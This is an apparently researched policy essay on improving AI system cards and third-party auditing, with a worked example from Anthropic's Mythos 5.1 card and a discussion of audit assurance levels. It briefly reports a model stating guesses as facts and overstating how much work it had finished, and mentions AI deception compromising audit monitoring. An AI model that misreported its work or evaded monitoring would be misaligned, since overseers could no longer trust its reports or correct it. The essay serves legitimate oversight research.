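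Even one developer's scores can be hard to compare across system cards. Anthropic combines many benchmarks into a single capability score and recalculates the whole scale as it adds models. On the September scale, Mythos 5 scored 159.46 and Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98, a gain of 2.52 points. A reader who used the June card's score for Mythos 5, 161.29, would calculate a gain of only 0.69 points. Neither gain is large compared with the margin of error, since the range for Mythos 5.1 runs from 158.20 to 169.00. Every table of such scores should include recalculated scores for older models, as Anthropic's did for Mythos 5.

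For each result, a table should give:

- the test and its version;
- the score and margin of error;
- the previous model's score on the same version;
- a human comparison, if there is one;
- the score that would concern the developer;
- who ran the test.

The table's columns should stay fixed, but its rows should change as tests become obsolete. Otherwise, the table might fill with tests that every new model passes. In June, Anthropic still included a set of automated research tasks, although Mythos 5 had passed the human-level threshold on all but one. By September, Anthropic had stopped running them. When a developer retires a test, the next card should keep its row and give the last score and the reason for retiring it.

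System cards should disclose corrections too. In June, Anthropic found that a test measuring how much a model could speed up another model's training had run on inconsistent hardware. After the fix, the score for an older model, Claude Mythos Preview, rose from about 42 times to 61 times. Anyone who compared the new model's score with the old published figure would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

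### A worked example

The September card's conclusion on automated AI research is a good test of these recommendations because the evidence is mixed and some of it is private. Under Anthropic's policy, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is dramatically speeding up the company's progress. For the second condition, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it can attribute to AI.

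A generic entry might read:

> **Automated AI research.** Assessing whether a model could automate AI research takes significant judgement. Anthropic considered evidence including benchmarks, staff experience and external testing by METR, and concluded that the model does not cross the relevant threshold and that the risk is low. Anthropic will continue to monitor this area.

Every sentence is accurate, but the entry could describe many other models. The next version uses facts from Anthropic's published card. The last column shows what a reader would still need.

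| Part of the entry | What the card supports | What the card does not supply |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Mythos 5.1 meets neither condition, and the risk is low | A full argument from "below the threshold" to "low risk", which is left to the August Risk Report |
| Why it was hard | Recent models beat the best human results on many older tests. Measures of research speed also lag behind events | How long the lag is |
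| Evidence for | Staff who used the model found it far from replacing senior researchers. It stated guesses as facts and overstated how much work it had finished. METR found it below expert level on tasks that needed judgement | How many staff gave a view, examples of the failures, and how often they happened |
| Evidence against | In METR's tests, it was markedly better than Fable 5 and Opus 5 at a constrained version of a contest in training a small language model quickly. Anthropic thinks it meaningfully speeds up research in many circumstances | An estimate of the speed-up |
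| What remains uncertain | METR thought Anthropic might have trained its models on similar tasks, which would make the contest result less telling. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic | What METR learned from a further source that it could not disclose |
| What would reverse it | A model that could replace all the research staff, or a sustained doubling of the pace because of AI | How long "sustained" means, and how close the current pace is to double |
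| What changed since June | Anthropic stopped running its old research tasks. It added CoBench, which tests whether a model can diagnose engineering problems that staff once solved | Why it no longer gives examples of the model's failures |
| What is withheld | Many internal measures of research speed, which Anthropic considers sensitive | What those measures are, and how strongly they support the conclusion |

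CoBench also shows that a result can be more useful when the developer interprets it. Anthropic expects that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85 per cent, so Mythos 5.1's lower score can help to rule out the danger that it could do so. A score above 85 per cent should make Anthropic reconsider, but it would not prove that a model could do the whole job, since finding the cause of a fault is only part of research.

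The most important gap concerns the pace of research. A small measurement error could have reversed the conclusion if AI had made Anthropic's progress 1.9 times as fast, but not if the figure had been 1.2. METR's estimate in November was about 1.9. If METR and Anthropic were measuring the same thing, readers of the September card should have known that the conclusion might soon depend on an error that small.

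In its review of the February Risk Report, METR thought the argument overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it, and recommended that Anthropic report earlier signs of progress. The September card treats acceleration as a separate condition, but many of the relevant measurements are still private.

The entry also needs to state which model it covers. AI can speed up a developer's research without being released, so the most relevant model may be an internal one. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos. In the September card, Anthropic said that this model was distinct from Mythos 5.1 and that it had no plans to release it publicly. Even if Mythos 5.1 poses a low risk, the internal model may not, so the entry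 should link directly to Anthropic's assessment of that model.

METR's evidence is narrower than its place in the card might suggest. METR tested the model's research abilities over ten working days and said it had not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. The evidence therefore supports Anthropic's view of what the model can do, but does not independently confirm that the risk is low.

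The specific entry takes more work to write and gives critics more to attack, so a developer's lawyers would probably prefer the generic one. But almost everything in the middle column was already public, so most of the extra work would be filling the gaps.

### Comparison with audit cards and evaluation cards

Researchers have proposed other standard formats for reporting AI tests. These describe the tests better than the worked entry does, but none is designed mainly to explain a release decision.

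Audit cards describe who did a test, what they tested and how, what access they had, any conflicts of interest, and who reviewed the work. Staufer and colleagues also ask evaluators to explain their choices, assumptions and limitations. The researchers scored 20 existing reports from 0 to 2 on how completely they described each point, not on the quality of the tests. The reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators had tested, but only 0.35 on access and 0.15 on the integrity of the process, which includes how a developer chose and paid its evaluators.

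This format would improve the worked entry. METR's statement in the September card says how long the test lasted and that METR could see the model's reasoning, but not whether Anthropic paid METR. A short audit card attached to each outside test would make such omissions easier to notice.

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers and proposes a set of short tables for each model. One table lists outside risk assessments, with the evaluator's name, the risk, the result and a link. The tables make gaps visible. In the sample card for OLMo-2, a small open model, every field in that table reads "N.A.", whereas a developer writing in prose could have skipped the subject. But "N.A." could mean that nobody did an assessment or that the researchers could not find one. System cards should use separate labels for "not tested", "tested but withheld" and "not relevant".

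Dhar and colleagues also want developers to give readers a form for challenging a claim, name the team that must respond, and publish a timetable for responses. Audit reports have nothing quite like this. It would suit system cards well, because much of the useful criticism comes from people the developer did not invite.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) is a working version of the layered approach. It links each score to the exact test, subset and scoring method that produced it, and offers separate views for researchers and policy readers. It also shows that outsiders rarely check results, since 98.2 per cent of the pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one organisation.

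The project gathers most of its information automatically, because people have rarely adopted documentation that they must fill in by hand. This low adoption is a serious objection to adding another section to system cards. Developers should let software collect scores, settings and dates from existing documents, but software cannot recover the reasons for a release decision if the developer never wrote them down.

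## What would keep system cards informative over time?

A good template alone will not keep system cards informative, because the people who fill it in will learn which sentences cause them no trouble and reuse them. British audit reports gradually filled with standard text even though the rules still called for specific descriptions. Several safeguards could give writers and reviewers better reasons to be specific, but nobody has tested them on system cards, so developers and regulators should also measure whether readers learn anything from the cards.

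### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed that independent auditors use private company information to verify leading developers' safety and security claims. They argue that publishing more cannot replace these audits, because some details should stay confidential and others mean little to readers without expert knowledge. Readers also can't tell from a published result whether the developer softened or withheld a worse one. Brundage and colleagues expect private evidence to become more important, partly because developers may keep their most dangerous systems for internal use.

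They want auditors to assess the whole company, because an audit of one model can be accurate and still mislead. The developer may run a riskier version for a particular customer, or give the audited model a new tool the week after the audit.

Auditors would also state how much confidence their work supports, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Length | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
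|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Testing several versions of a model from outside, some private documents, and the company's word on much else | Gaps between written policy and practice, undisclosed systems, deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or longer | Partial access to the model's internals, company records, staff interviews, and repeats of some of the company's own tests | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
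| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine any decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

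Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January they thought AAL-3 was very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, and they called their cost estimates very uncertain.

Any system card that mentions outside testing could usefully give the level of that testing, meaning how long it lasted and how much access the testers had. A finding of "no evidence of dangerous hacking ability" is weak reassurance after three weeks of testing without internal access, and much stronger after a year with full access.

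Under the proposal, the company's board would receive a full report covering the scope, any exclusions, the assurance level, the conclusions, the reasoning and recommended fixes. The public would get a standard summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions. The company could publish this summary itself, with the auditor's confirmation that it was fair.

That is more than shareholders learned from the old three-paragraph audit report, but it leaves out the reasoning, which readers need most when a judgement was hard. The public summary should also give the auditor's main reason for each conclusion and any reservations, and describe what the company refused to show.

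### Cost, expertise and independence

The largest developers could afford regular audits. AAL-1 audits of four models a year would cost a company $1.2–2.4 million. That is less than 0.5 per cent of $500 million, the revenue at which California's strictest rules begin. Start-ups would find this harder. Brundage and colleagues concede that some might abandon products, and Desai warns that expensive assurance could exclude smaller firms.

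The shortage of experts is more worrying. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist non-profits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI. Demand is growing quickly because six American companies have promised to hire auditors by the end of December and Illinois now requires frontier developers to have annual independent audits. The Illinois law also sets rules for publishing the results, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, which advised on the bill, adds that California will bar unregistered people and companies from offering AI audits. A register can exclude some unqualified auditors, but it doesn't train new ones. If demand exceeds supply, some auditors will probably rush their work.

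Developers that choose and pay their auditors can also replace them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, a regulator's fund or an industry levy could pay instead, but they found too little evidence to recommend one. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, starting with members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. An auditor's next fee would then depend less on its verdict, but developers could still influence the choice of auditors unless someone else ran the fund.

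A financially independent auditor can also be accused of bias. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement long concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. Readers could judge such complaints better if evaluators described themselves more fully. Only 3 of the 20 test reports that Staufer and colleagues examined described the evaluators' backgrounds.

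Brundage and colleagues also worry that audits could become box-ticking. They propose keeping the general goals fixed and letting the methods change with the technology. The audit record suggests that flexibility is not enough, because American auditors had considerable freedom in describing critical audit matters (CAMs) but still kept their wording close to one another's.

The proposal comes from people with an interest in its success. Its lead author also leads AVERI, an institute that promotes frontier AI auditing. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes it as a think tank that plans pilot projects but does not aim to be the auditor itself. Several co-authors work for organisations that could be hired to do such audits. Their arguments may still be right, but someone else should check their estimates of cost and readiness.

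### A section the reviewer writes and signs

External reviewers should write their own section of the system card, next to the key judgements, so that the developer can't reduce a mixed review to its most favourable sentence. They should state which judgements they examined, what access they had, who paid them and whether they agree with the developer.

A named person should sign this section. Brundage and colleagues cite research on financial audits in which signatures improved results. They add that a signature could discourage a lead auditor from acting as a front for a subcontractor who did all the real work.

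Auditors write critical audit matters, but firm templates and clients' comments still shape them, so independent authorship alone won't keep system cards informative. The reviewer's contract should therefore let the developer correct factual errors and request security redactions, but not edit the conclusions. It should also set a deadline for the developer's comments, so that the developer can't delay publication until after customers have chosen a model.

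The contract should give the reviewer the right to publish any remaining disagreement. Under Brundage and colleagues' proposal, the auditor would record the company's objections and include them in the final report where appropriate, and an arbitrator could settle disputes. If the company withheld evidence without adequate justification, the auditor would draw an unfavourable inference from its absence.

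Brundage and colleagues also expect developers to fix many problems before the auditor publishes. This makes models safer, but readers of a clean report might never learn that the first version of the safety argument was wrong. The reviewer should list any objection that led to an important change. METR did something similar when it published its original review of Anthropic's February Risk Report.

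A reviewer may still withhold criticism to protect its access to the next model. The right to disagree would be more useful if a law barred developers from ending a reviewer's access over a critical review.

### Inspection that penalises vague text

American auditors copied one another's critical audit matters (CAMs) because they feared inspection. Griffith and colleagues therefore suggest refocusing standards, guidance and inspections to reward specific reporting and make it less risky for auditors to differ from their peers.

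Inspectors of AI reviewers could keep system cards informative by choosing most files at random and the rest from reviewers who write the most generic entries. They would never choose a file because its entry was unusual. For each file, they would compare the published entry with the reviewer's private records.

If the records show that a safeguard failed in 9 of 40 attempts but the published entry mentions only "areas for improvement", the inspector should penalise the reviewer for leaving out the finding. If the safeguard failed 9 times in each year, the reviewer could repeat last year's sentence without penalty, so inspectors should not rely on a score of how similar the two entries are.

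Brundage and colleagues want a body modelled on the PCAOB to set standards for AI auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. They suggest it could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. If the two auditors reached different conclusions, the body would learn more than it could by checking whether the first had completed every form.

The interviews make it reasonable to infer that this kind of inspection would help, but the audit studies did not test it. Inspectors would need enough expertise to recognise an important omission, and whoever hires them would have to compete with audit firms for the few people who have it.

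### Changing part of the review team

Developers should change reviewers sometimes, but the evidence does not support replacing the whole team often. In Germany, the wording of key audit matters (KAMs) changed sharply when a new audit firm took over, but nobody showed that investors learned more from the new text.

Rotation would be harder in AI, where few reviewers are qualified and each needs time to understand a developer's systems. It also conflicts with AAL-3, under which the lead auditor stays for several years.

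A compromise is to keep the lead reviewer for several years but give one or two key judgements each year to another organisation. That organisation should write its entry before reading the lead reviewer's. If it reports an important weakness that the lead reviewer has never mentioned, readers will learn something about both the model and the lead reviewer.

### Legal protection that does not excuse the risk

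In some experiments, mock jurors blamed an auditor less for an error if the auditor had warned readers about that part of the accounts. If courts treated system cards the same way, a developer could list every danger its lawyers could think of and use the list as a defence.

Brundage and colleagues propose limited "safe harbours" to protect auditors and researchers who act in good faith and follow good practice. They warn against a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm. They also oppose giving developers broad immunity in exchange for shallow audits.

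The law could protect candid statements in system cards without protecting the conduct they describe. Suppose a developer discloses that testers got past a safeguard in 3 per cent of attempts, and a criminal later gets past it too. The disclosure alone should not prove that the developer was negligent, but the victim should still be able to argue that releasing the model with that safeguard was negligent. The developer should not be able to sue a reviewer for reporting the 3 per cent figure in good faith.

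Such protection might not change much, since the American auditors interviewed avoided unusual wording even though they had little fear of lawsuits over CAMs. Changing what inspectors penalise therefore seems more urgent.

### A trial of whether key judgements inform readers

Share prices are a poor measure of whether system cards inform the public, so researchers need another outcome. They could test whether key judgements help experts predict what outsiders later discover about a model. One possible trial would use the following design:

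- **Readers:** 120 people who use system cards at work, including safety researchers, corporate buyers and government officials.
- **Cards:** 12 new cards from several developers, published over a year. Each reader spends three hours on each of four cards.
- **Comparison:** Two of the reader's cards include the key judgements. In the other two, an ordinary summary of the same length replaces them. The organisers assign the versions at random, so 20 people read each version of each card.
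- **Outcome:** For each card, readers estimate the probability of ten events in the next six months, such as an outside evaluator reporting that the model completed a specified hacking task.

The organisers would score each forecast by its squared error, so a lower score is better. A reader who gives an event a 70 per cent chance scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

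The key judgements would fail if they improved the average score by less than 0.02. A reader gains about that much by raising a forecast from 60 to 63 per cent for an event that then happens. A worse average score would be a more serious failure, because it would suggest that the key judgements had misled readers.

With 120 questions, chance might typically move the measured improvement by about 0.01 in either direction, assuming the questions are independent and the key judgements shift the average forecast by about ten percentage points. Key judgements that did not help would then pass only about once in 40 trials. But questions about the same model are likely to be related, so the uncertainty would be larger. The organisers should run a pilot before settling on 12 cards.

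Readers would have to make their forecasts before the card's public release, or the comparison group could look up the missing key judgements. Someone who has not read the key judgements should write the questions, so that the questions don't favour the subjects those judgements cover.

The trial would predict outside test results better than serious incidents, which are rare. A good warning may also prevent the incident it describes. If a developer repairs a safeguard after reading its own draft, readers who predicted a failure will score badly even though the warning worked. Researchers should therefore interpret the results alongside a record of what the developer changed.

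### Tracking text and decisions

Researchers could also use the similarity measures from audit research to track how much of each key judgement repeats the previous release's text, and they should compare this with changes in the test results. If a model's score on a biology test rises from 40 to 70 per cent but 95 per cent of the explanation stays the same, someone should ask why the explanation changed so little.

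Researchers should track the content of system cards as well as the wording, since software can easily reword a paragraph. *ES-Trace* (2026) scores model cards on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing, such as licensing and acknowledgement of sources, and tracks the scores across releases. It found that disclosure varied substantially between models but was largely similar within each model family. Researchers could use the same method to check whether a developer had stopped reporting failures, human comparisons or reasons for doubt.

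Developers could record which decisions changed because they had to publish a judgement. The PCAOB asked audit partners about similar changes after the rule took effect, so partners had to remember what they would otherwise have done. A developer could avoid relying on memory by writing down its planned tests, safeguards and release date before anyone drafts the key judgements, then logging each change and the reason for it. For example, safety staff might add a test after realising that they couldn't name any result that would reverse their conclusion.

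An external reviewer should check the log against dated documents, because a developer may want credit for changes it had already planned. A log that lists no changes would suggest that publication had not affected the developer's decisions, though the card might still inform readers.

### Why the measures should come before the rule

Researchers and regulators should choose their measures and pass marks before any rule on key judgements takes effect. Researchers disputed whether British audits improved after 2013, and the answer depended partly on the accruals formula and the years sampled. Agreeing on these beforehand would have made it harder to dismiss an unwelcome result or choose a convenient one.

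Chance alone can produce an apparent success if researchers try enough measures. With 20 independent measures and the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. As a precaution in AI audits, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors record their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see the results.

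Researchers also need to collect evidence from before the rule, because developers may start changing their cards as soon as they expect it. Some American companies similarly seem to have changed their accounting during dry runs for CAMs.

The organisers should publish the scoring method and pass mark early but keep the forecasting questions secret until the developer has finished the card. A developer that knew the questions could write key judgements that answered them and leave other readers no better informed.
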